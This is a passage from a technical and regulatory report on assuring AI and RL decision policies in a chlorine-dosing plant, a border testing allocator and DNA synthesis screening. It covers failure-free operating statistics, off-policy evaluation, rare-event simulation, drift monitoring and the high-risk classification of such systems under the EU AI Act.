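A triage agency has no safe fallback like the chlorine plant's fixed dose. If it holds everyone until they are tested, the laboratory can test only 1,000 of each day's 10,000 arrivals, and 63,000 people are waiting after a week. If it releases everyone untested, 20 infected travellers enter each day.

A DNA synthesis company has to choose which orders to hold for review, because holding them all would soon overwhelm its reviewers and delay medical research, and shipping them all would make screening pointless. An outbreak team also has to choose which alerts to investigate, since investigating every one would leave nobody for the serious ones.

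The fallback for a triage policy is therefore a simpler triage policy. Random selection is a good candidate at the border because it needs no forecasts and treats countries equally, but it finds two infected travellers a day instead of the allocator's six. The agency needs to decide in advance which problems justify that loss. A software fault that assigns tests to the wrong countries probably does, but stale results from one small port probably don't.

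Simple checks outside the policy can still reject a list with more than 1,000 names, keep the random tests out of the allocator's control and raise an alarm if a country goes a week without a test. None of them can guarantee that the agency will catch an infected traveller.

Bastani and colleagues planned to use no more than 80% of each laboratory's capacity, because results slow down when a laboratory has no slack. Some remote ports had unreliable internet connections, so Eva calculated each day's allocations in the morning, and a port that went offline later would presumably still have had its list.

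### Unequal burdens and people who adapt

Targeted testing puts most of the inconvenience on a few groups. In the example from 1 September, Eva's method would have tested nearly everyone from a type with 2.89 infections per 1,000. About 997 of every 1,000 people tested from that type would have been uninfected. Most travellers from elsewhere with the same personal risk would not have been tested.

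The burden can extend beyond the airport because Greece used Eva's estimates to help decide which countries to "grey-list", which changed the rules for everyone travelling from them. Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average helps accuracy, but it makes a safe country with few travellers look riskier than it is and a dangerous one look safer. Raw counts are worse because a country that gets ten times as many tests as another with the same infection rate will appear to have ten times as many cases.

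The agency could limit this by capping the share of travellers it tests from any country. Suppose one country sends 500 travellers a day, four of them infected, and the allocator would test them all. Testing only half of them would miss two infections on average, while using the 250 freed tests on other travellers at random would find 0.4. Overall, the cap would miss about 1.6 more infections a day. The allocator can calculate this figure for ministers and the public, who have to decide whether it is acceptable.

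People also change their behaviour in response to the rules. A traveller might avoid a test by connecting through a country with fewer checks, and an importer might use a port where inspectors rarely open containers. A smuggler could send clean shipments for months to earn a low risk score. The old records would then be misleading even if they were complete.

Random checks help because nobody can predict them. If inspectors open 5% of all containers at random, an importer who knows this can expect a 64% chance of at least one inspection over 20 shipments. This deters only people who know they are carrying something, so it doesn't deter an infected tourist who has no symptoms.

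Adaptation also creates a conflict with openness. Officials need to understand the policy to supervise it, and travellers deserve to know why they are tested. But publishing the exact current testing rates would help people avoid the checks. An agency could publish the general method and its past results, and give the current rates only to an independent reviewer.

### Screening orders for DNA

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that DNA synthesis is a natural place for a safety check because it turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the synthesis company compares each order with lists of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and people review the orders that the software flags. Reviewers sometimes ask the customer for more information. Legal duties and the standard ISO 20688-2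 also affect what a company has to do.

DNA order screening relies mainly on a similarity search, not a policy trained by RL. An RL tool could in principle rank flagged orders for review, but it would need a reward. Basing that reward on actual misuse would be difficult because confirmed attempts are presumably very rare and the company seldom learns what happens to the DNA it ships. If developers instead rewarded the tool for agreeing with past reviewers, it would also learn their mistakes.

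Even ordinary screening tools were hard to compare until recently. Beal, Carter and colleagues wrote in *Workshop Report* (2022) that there were no shared materials or methods for testing them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since built a test set of sequences based on current screening recommendations. It sent them to tool developers without the answers, then compared the results.

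*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) found that all the tools had a sensitivity above 95% and an accuracy above 97%. Sensitivity is the share of concerning sequences that a tool flags, and accuracy is the share of all sequences that it labels correctly. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest. They disagreed because they defined a concerning sequence differently or used different search methods. A company could therefore change its tool's results by changing a definition, without changing the quality of the software.

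The test was blinded, which is a strength, but several of the study's authors work for organisations that develop screening tools. Laird and colleagues describe the baseline they tested as a minimum acceptable level of performance, so the test does not show how well the tools would handle harder cases. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that AI-assisted design strains screening based on similarity, because a sequence can keep a hazardous function while looking less like known examples.

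A company also can't predict its review workload from a tool's accuracy on a test set. Suppose a tool has exactly 95% sensitivity and 97% accuracy. If half the test sequences were harmless, it correctly cleared 99% of the harmless ones; if nine-tenths were, it cleared only 97.2%. On 10,000 orders, ten of them concerning, the tool would wrongly flag about 100 harmless orders in the first case and 280 in the second, even though the published scores are the same. The company needs to know the false-alarm rate on its own mix of orders before it can decide how many reviewers to hire.

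Some newer tools check a design before anyone places an order. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for AI agents that help design changes to genomes, includes a screen that runs before the system releases any laboratory instructions. The screen gave the expected verdict on all eight test designs, of which four were harmless therapies and four were concerning. But the developers had used the same eight designs to specify what the screen's rules should do, and they say they have not measured error rates on new ones. Even on eight new designs, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 30%.

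Neither result measures how well human reviewers make the final decision. If the software flags 95% of concerning orders and reviewers correctly stop 90% of those, the company stops 85.5% of all concerning orders. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for every real problem may stop fewer than 90%, and automation bias could lead them to trust a reassuring score from the software. A company could measure reviewers' performance by planting test orders in the review queue, with the same kind of safeguard as for the planted chlorine doses.

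## What simulations, records and operating hours can prove

A genome-design screen that is wrong 30% of the time would still get eight designs in a row right about one time in 17, so a perfect score on eight designs proves little. Similarly, a year without an accident proves little about the safety of a chlorine controller.

The three views of assurance differ most over how much evidence is enough. Engineers who protect the process from the policy need strong quantitative evidence only for the simple protective equipment. Those who argue that the policy itself is safe need such evidence for a neural network, including in conditions it rarely meets. Supporters of trials must decide how long a trial has to run before its results are informative.

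### Counting failure-free years

Suppose a tool responds to $n$ separate demands and fails each one with probability $p$. It gets through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tool runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After $T$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on $\lambda$ is about $3/T$.

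| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| Fails on less than 1% of demands | 299 demands |
| Fails on less than 0.2% of demands | 1,497 demands |
| Fails less than once in 100,000 hours | About 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| Fails less than once in a million hours | About 3 million hours, or 342 years |

For 99% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, replace the 3 with 4.6.

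The 0.2% in the table is the limit calculated earlier for the chlorine cut-off, assuming the plant needs it once every two years. Staff can test the cut-off without waiting for a real overdose by feeding the analyser a strong sample and checking whether the pump stops. At five tests a day on a duplicate rig, 1,497 tests take ten months. The policy can't be tested this quickly, because its failures may depend on weeks of weather and water use.

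According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), a 95% bound means that a tool with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the tool has a 95% chance of meeting the target. A plant manager is more likely to ask how likely the tool is to keep running without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that an observer who starts with no information and then sees $t$ hours without a failure should give even odds on another $t$ hours without one. After one clean year, that observer would give the tool a 50% chance of a second.

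### When the bound applies

Ladkin and Littlewood list strict conditions for these calculations. Each demand must be independent of the last, the probability of failure must stay constant, somebody must detect every failure, and future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones. In one example they mention, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of records with a good GPS signal would not have revealed the dependence.

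Assuming independent trials is a particular problem for control policies, because consecutive steps share the same weather, water and sensors. A year of chlorine dosing contains 105,120 five-minute steps. If those steps were independent, a year without failures would suggest a failure probability below 3 in 100,000 per step. But if the controller fails only in severe heatwaves and the year had one heatwave, the record contains only one trial of that condition.

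Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the whole approach. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. A company with ten plants could collect 34 years of operation in under three and a half years, but none of its controllers would have run long enough to show a fault that takes five years to appear.

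Defenders of the statistics reply that an input that makes software fail will do so every time, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. This is reasonable for a frozen policy, because its inputs vary randomly with weather, demand and equipment faults. When the formula's conditions do not hold, a clean record usually proves less than the formula suggests, so $3/n$ is best treated as the strongest claim the record could support.

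### Testing a new policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation avoids the wait by using decisions that staff have already made. The simplest method gives each record a weight according to how likely the new policy would have been to make the same decisions:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i$$

Here $\pi$ gives the new policy's probability of each action, $\mu$ gives the staff's, $R_i$ is the total reward in record $i$, and $N$ is the number of records. In a one-step problem, if staff chose the policy's action a quarter of the time, each matching record counts four times to make up for the cases where staff chose something else.

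A fixed policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so any record with a different action gets a weight of zero. Suppose past staff matched its choice 70% of the time at each step. Over 10 steps, about $10{,}000 \times 0.7^{10} = 282$ of 10,000 records match at every step. Over 20 steps, about eight do, and each has a weight of more than 1,250. If a serious accident follows 1% of such sequences, those eight records will probably include none. A day of chlorine dosing has 288 steps, and at that match rate no utility has enough records to expect one complete match.

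The *effective sample size* measures this loss. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the formula

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 99 records each have a weight of 1 and one record has a weight of 99, the effective sample size of the 100 records is about four, because that one record has half the total weight.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that few patient records could be used to evaluate a learned policy for sepsis treatment. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight, meaning that their treatment matched the policy's choices. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167. The patients who matched the learned policy were also unusual, staying in intensive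 care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients.

One estimator even ranked a policy of never treating anyone as better than both the doctors' decisions and the learned policy. The only patients who matched the no-treatment policy were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with. Gottesman and colleagues also compared deaths with how closely doctors' doses matched a policy's, as had been done for the AI Clinician. In that comparison, random doses and no treatment looked about as good as the learned policy.

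### Adding a model to the records

The *doubly robust* estimator adds a model that predicts the reward of actions nobody took, then uses the records to correct the model's errors. For a single decision, it is

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat{q}(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat{q}(s_i, a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the model's prediction and $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the new policy would take. If the model predicts a good outcome in 90% of cases, but the weighted records show that it overestimates by six points, the result is 84%. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the model or the weights are correct.

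When sequences have many steps, few records remain near the end to correct the model, so its errors stay in the estimate. In the sepsis study, the model-based estimate of the policy's value was about 70, although a value of about 50 would mean that no patient died. The doubly robust estimate suggested that the policy might beat the doctors, but that advantage disappeared with an estimator that used no model.

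The data needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions (Guo, 2017, *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*). *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) reduces this problem by estimating how often the new policy would reach each state, instead of looking for whole sequences that match. But the chlorine controller's state includes the chlorine in every pipe, and the records contain readings from only a few points.

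### Reasons that nobody wrote down

*Hidden confounding* occurs when something missing from the records affects both the decision and the outcome. For example, an operator might hear by telephone that a water main has burst and raise the chlorine dose. If the records show the high dose and the contaminated water that followed, but not the burst, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that high doses are harmful.

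Border officers may test people who look ill. Suppose 10 of 1,000 travellers from one country are infected, and five of those ten are visibly ill. If officers test these five and 95 others at random, their 100 tests will find about 5.5 infections on average. An allocator that has only the passenger list cannot identify the travellers who look ill, so if it selects 100 people from that country, it will find about one infection on average.

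Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that a small amount of confounding at every decision can cause bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If each step's weight is 10% too high, the product of the weights after 20 steps is 6.7 times its correct value. The researchers calculate useful worst-case bounds for when confounding affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival.

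Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derive bounds on a policy's performance for processes with no fixed end. But *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when a hidden factor persists over time. A burst main that affects the water for three days is one such factor.

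Recorded factors can mislead too. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated RL policies for stroke drugs on the records of 44,894 patients in South Korea. Although there were only two decisions per patient, the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward under the new policy.

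One reward design gave an apparent improvement of 0.0101 over the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002. The result also passed a standard check for hidden confounding. But the reward depended on patients' disability after three months, which reflects how ill they were on arrival as well as how well the treatment worked. When Rhee subtracted the outcome that patients' condition on arrival predicted, the improvement fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance.

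The adjustment may also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates this at about a quarter, too little to explain a fall of three-quarters. The study is a single-author preprint based on one registry, but its test is easy to copy. A utility could check whether a chlorine policy still looks better after adjusting for the weather and incoming water quality.

The border agency can use its 100 random tests a day to evaluate a new allocator that has never chosen anybody, because random selection with known probabilities removes hidden confounding. Over 90 days, about 900 of the 9,000 random tests would fall on travellers whom the new allocator would have selected. If the allocator finds infections at three times the rate of random selection, those 900 tests would detect about five. That count is compatible with anything from no improvement to a more than sixfold gain, so the agency would need several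 seasons of data or more random tests a day.

### Making rare disasters common in a simulator

Plain simulation is faster than real operation, but it too needs many runs to estimate the probability of a rare failure. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of an estimated failure probability as $(1-p)/(pN)$ for $N$ runs. To estimate a probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that value, a developer needs about 100 million runs.

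*Subset simulation* divides the rare event into stages that are easier to reach. For the chlorine plant, six stages could be far-end residuals below 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 mg/L. The simulator saves the runs that reach one stage and continues from them with new random weather and faults. If a tenth of runs pass each of the six stages, the probability of the final event is

$$p = 0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$$

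With 1,000 runs per stage, this takes about 6,000 runs instead of 100 million, although the standard error is about 23% at best.

*Importance sampling* simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then gives those runs less weight in the results. If heatwaves occur in 1% of real weeks but 50% of simulated ones, each simulated heatwave counts as a fiftieth of a run. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that an adaptive version of this method accurately estimated probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000 in numerical examples. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for automated driving, practitioners said they already used similar methods but struggled when a scenario had many variables.

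All these methods estimate the failure probability of the simulated plant. If the simulator gives a probability of one in a million per week, but omits a type of valve fault that causes a failure in one week in 10,000, the true probability is about 100 times higher. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect the real world.

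A utility can check part of the calculation against its own records, because the far-end residual should fall below 0.25 or 0.20 mg/L about as often in the simulator as in the records. The records can't confirm the lower stages if the residual has never fallen that far. Until somebody can check those stages, rare-event simulation is more useful for finding ways the controller might fail and comparing two versions of it than for stating how often it will fail.

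### How much prior evidence is worth

Bayesian methods allow an assessor to combine an operating record with earlier evidence. The usual version requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before operation begins, which few assessors can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement about the rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. The method considers every distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the operating record is included.

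Suppose the assessor starts with confidence $a$ that the failure rate is no higher than a target $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less strict limit $b$. After $T$ clean hours, the lowest possible confidence is

$$\frac{a\,e^{-\varepsilon T}}{a\,e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-a)\,e^{-bT}}$$

This distribution puts a good controller exactly at the target and a bad one just above the limit, where it is most likely to have survived by luck. Here is how long it takes to reach 95% confidence in a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, when the target is one in a million:

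| Confidence before operation | Clean running needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37 years |
| 80% | 20 years |
| 90% | 9.5 years |
| 95% | None |

The result depends mostly on the prior, so the assessor needs to be able to justify it. One possible source is the supplier's history. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects, and the observer started with no information, the expected chance of success in the next one is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes would give 90%. But the assessor would have to know that all eight controllers met the target of one failure in a million hours, and showing this through failure-free operation would take 342 years per controller.

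Weaker claims are more practical. If both the target and the limit are ten times less strict, an assessor who starts at 90% needs just under a year.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could make the required amount of testing feasible for autonomous vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) identifies two ways such calculations can still be too optimistic. Its example is software that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. The software can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

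After a failure, an assessor can regain 95% confidence through enough further operation without failures if the log records only that one failure occurred. If the log also records which of the two types of failure it was, the most cautious assessor may never regain that confidence. They could have believed beforehand that good software almost never makes that particular mistake, so a single case is strong evidence that this software is not good. They can regain confidence if earlier evidence shows that even good software makes both types of mistake at some minimum rate. A chlorine log should therefore record false trips separately from missed overdoses.

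Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who is not sure that successive decisions are independent. The assessor's lowest possible confidence first rises as clean decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long clean run might mean that the software is reliable, or that it has only faced easy conditions.

The same paper describes a scheme by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini in which a company starts with a small deployment, claims safety only for a short period ahead, and extends both as it builds up a record of safe operation. For a water company, this could mean one plant for three months, then two plants for six. The scheme limits how many customers depend on an unproven controller, but it can't rule out a disaster in the first month.

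### When the policy or the plant changes

Daniels and Tudor say that any software change restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. If a utility retrains its controller every night, no version has more than 24 failure-free hours. Even after a full 24 hours, the upper bound on the failure rate from that version's data alone is three failures a day.

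Retraining a tool after a failure doesn't restore the confidence lost because of that failure. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The most frequent faults appear first, so each later fix removes less risk. A fix may also introduce a new fault.

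After an update, an assessor might still count some of the old version's operating record by arguing that the new version is at least as safe. A utility could feed last year's readings to both versions and list every case in which their doses differ. The old record is still relevant where the doses agree. A different dose would have changed the later readings too, so comparing the versions in those cases requires a simulator.

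Evidence for a frozen policy can also stop applying. A new probe may read slightly higher than the old one, which changes every input. Changes in weather or demand alter how often the policy meets difficult conditions. Suppose a plant has run for ten years without a failure, with ten heatwave days each year, giving an overall bound of 0.3 failures a year. If heatwaves increase to 40 days a year, that bound no longer applies. The 100 failure-free heatwave days still limit the chance of failure to about 3% per heatwave day, but 40 such days could produce up to 1.2 failures a year. The utility can make this calculation only if it recorded the conditions along with the failures.

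Monitoring can show when conditions have drifted. At the chlorine plant, software could predict the far-end residual from the dose 12 hours earlier and compare it with the reading. Let $z_t$ be the amount by which day $t$'s average reading falls short of the prediction, divided by its normal day-to-day standard deviation. A *cumulative sum* adds up small shortfalls that persist:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

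with an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds 5. If the residual drops by one standard deviation and stays there, the alarm takes about ten days on average. A rule that waits for a single day three standard deviations below the prediction takes about 44. With normally distributed, independent errors, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once in two and a half years.

Ten days is soon enough to notice that warmer water is using up more chlorine, but a failed pump needs a much faster response, which the cut-off is meant to provide. The alarm also does not show whether the policy is safe in the new conditions. The utility should decide beforehand whether an alarm will lead to an investigation, tighter dose limits or a return to the fallback.

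The border agency can detect a change in its passengers within a day, because it has the passenger list. But a new strain may arrive without any such change, and then only tests will reveal it. The 100 random tests a day find about six infections a month. Suppose the agency sounds an alarm at 12 infections in a month. If the infection rate doubles, the alarm will sound in only about half of months. If the rate stays the same, it will sound falsely in about one month in 50.

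### Claims for the two examples

None of this evidence can show within a few years that the chlorine policy causes a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. A utility that needs such a low rate has to rely mostly on dose limits, the cut-off and other equipment that engineers can test separately, and check that these protect against low doses as well as high ones. The border agency has no equivalent equipment, so it should make a more modest claim, such as that it finds more infections than random selection would without neglecting any country.

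| Evidence | Chlorine controller | Test allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free operation | After one year, fewer than three detectable failures a year, for one version in similar conditions | Reliability of the software, but not the number of infections it misses |
| Deliberate tests | Failure of the cut-off on less than 0.2% of demands, after 1,497 clean tests | Failure to reject less than 1% of faulty lists, after 299 clean tests |
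| Old records | Which doses staff have tried, and in what conditions; not the risk over a full day of new doses | Likely hit rate of a new allocator, if the agency knows the past chances of selection |
| Rare-event simulation | Ways to reach a dangerous dose, and which version reaches one less often | How quickly different versions respond to invented outbreaks |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Less than one failure in 10,000 hours after about a year, if 90% prior confidence is justified | Rate of software faults, with the same need for a justified prior |
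| Continued monitoring | Whether chlorine decay still matches the conditions behind the evidence | Whether random tests suggest a change in the infection rate |

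## Which standards and laws apply in each sector

A utility may never collect this kind of evidence unless somebody can require it to, and that depends on how binding the documents covering its tool are. A law binds everyone within its scope. A mandatory sector standard binds one industry because a law or regulator backs it. A voluntary standard binds only organisations that adopt it or sign a contract requiring it. Guidance is advisory, and a draft can still change.

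As of December 2026, most documents written specifically for AI in infrastructure are guidance, drafts, or laws whose main requirements have not yet taken effect. The rules already in force mostly concern water, electricity or medicine, and apply whether a person or a software tool makes the decisions.

### General documents on AI, safety and security

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report usually called TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment (such as a separate cut-off for a chlorine-control policy), and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The certification company Nemko explains that a technical report offers information and good practice rather than mandatory requirements, so an assessor can't pass or fail a plant against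 TR 5469.

Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes a document that covers the same three uses and works alongside existing functional safety standards. The British body, BSI, adds that it applies to all types of AI and has specific details on machine learning, which includes RL. But the work is slow, and the comment period on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives worked examples, closed only in April 2026. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the older standard that TS 22440 would supplement, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

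IEC 62443, a voluntary series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, deals with intruders who might change the dose or falsify the readings. Plant owners divide their networks into zones, control the connections between them and choose a security level for each zone. This would help isolate a test bench from the pumps, but the policy can still choose a bad dose without any intrusion.

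*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write a common "profile" for critical infrastructure, a version of its voluntary AI risk framework adapted to the sector. The note's examples include plant monitors that watch for conditions outside their "verified regions of validity" and optimisation software that degrades gracefully while alerting its supervisors. These correspond closely to an operating envelope and a fallback. The note also lists deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs, but it doesn't mention RL.

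The note sets no requirements. NIST's *Concept Note* page invited operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and help shape the text. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the planned profile as a guide to practices for operators "to consider", so the finished version would not bind utilities either. The CISA guidance on operational technology is also non-binding.

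US federal agencies have firmer rules for their own tools. Under the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such tools before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the tool. A federal border agency's allocator would probably count as high-impact, but the memorandum doesn't cover a town's water plant. Each agency checks its own tools, and its chief AI officer can grant waivers.

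### Is the chlorine controller high-risk in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Annex III* lists high-risk uses, including AI "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Recital 55* of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, such systems are on the list because their failure may endanger life and health on a large scale.

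In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used only to optimise performance, for convenience or for similar non-safety purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

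On a plain reading, the chlorine controller is a safety component even if its supplier describes it as a way to save chemicals, because too low a dose lets pathogens survive. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports a similar example from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency is a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. That example comes from the rules for products, but the definition is the same.

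The draft examples for infrastructure make the answer less certain. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network but gives no example of dosing. It excludes software that forecasts electricity demand because "core safety functions are handled separately". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the guidelines as a "narrow gateway" that requires a system to meet several conditions together.

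A water utility would be wise to assume that its controller is high-risk. It could argue that its safety functions are separate too, because it has dose limits and a cut-off. If regulators agreed, a plant that protected its process well would avoid the duties on the policy. The argument has some logic, since engineers who take the first view give the policy no credit anyway. But the controller changes the water, unlike a demand forecast, which doesn't change anything on the grid. It is closer to AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, which the Commission counts as high-risk. The RL traffic controllers that Al Rafi and colleagues tested would therefore be high-risk in a European city. The dose limits can also be wrong in warm weather, and then only the policy protects the town from weakly chlorinated water.

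Limiting the controller to giving advice may not keep it out of the high-risk category. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft guidelines, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Yet some of the Commission's grid examples seem to depend on it. Software that warns a control room about a likely outage is not high-risk, partly because it "only enriches the decision-making options". Software that detects unusual patterns in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not when an operator checks its findings. A chlorine tool that only displays a suggested dose could fit either description.

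These examples don't settle the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, authorities will probably still use them as a benchmark, and a final version is due before the duties begin.

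### Travellers, patients and cargo

Annex III is clearer about the allocator. It covers AI that public authorities use to assess risks, expressly including health risks, posed by a person who intends to enter or has entered an EU country. An allocator that ranks named passengers for testing does this. A tool that only estimated infection rates by country might fall outside Annex III, but Greece's Eva also assigned tests to passengers according to their type. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people, and estimating someone's health risk from their movements is probably profiling.

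The annex also covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which would include software that sets the order in which an emergency department sees patients. The AI Clinician would not fall into this category because it recommends doses for patients already in intensive care, but it could become high-risk through the separate rules for medical devices.

No entry clearly covers software that chooses which containers to open or which DNA orders to review. An agency could use the same algorithm to screen passengers and cargo but face strict duties only for screening passengers, because the Act focuses on risks to individuals and their rights. Yet a missed pest or pathogen can do more harm than a missed traveller.

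### Who checks, and from when

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) summarises the duties of providers and deployers. The *provider*, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks throughout development, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system complies and register it. The *deployer*, here the utility or border agency, must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell affected people about the AI.

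For both examples, the provider assesses its own system. Within Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems such as face recognition. Market surveillance authorities can investigate later, but no independent body has to approve the chlorine controller before it doses water. AMLAS-RL provides more separation, because a second team writes tests that the developers don't see.

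A border agency must also assess the allocator's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This duty doesn't apply to infrastructure systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was seeking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Agencies will have to use the final template and send the results to the authorities.

A utility can become a provider without writing any software, by substantially modifying a high-risk system, putting its own name on one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a supplier might sell a coagulant optimiser and state that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system. If a utility uses it to control disinfection anyway, the utility takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier would normally have to hand over documentation and describe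 known failure modes, but this supplier's statement would exempt it, so the utility would have to document a neural network it didn't train.

The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private water company could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the requirements. It is unclear whether retraining the policy every night would count as a significant design change.

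The Act also lets developers test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before they sell it, if they follow a written plan. Each country must have at least one *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised test programme, by 2 August 2027. People who take the third view could use either route to collect evidence from operators before the tool is used more widely.

### The unfinished European standards

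A provider that follows a *harmonised standard* gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its adoption date as 12 July 2026 and lists it as in force from 14 October. But CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) ties the presumption of conformity to citation in the Official Journal, so the October date does not by itself give a provider any legal benefit. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, states that the standard is not specific to any sector. It governs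 how a provider organises its work and sets no limit on how often a system, such as a chlorine controller, may fail.

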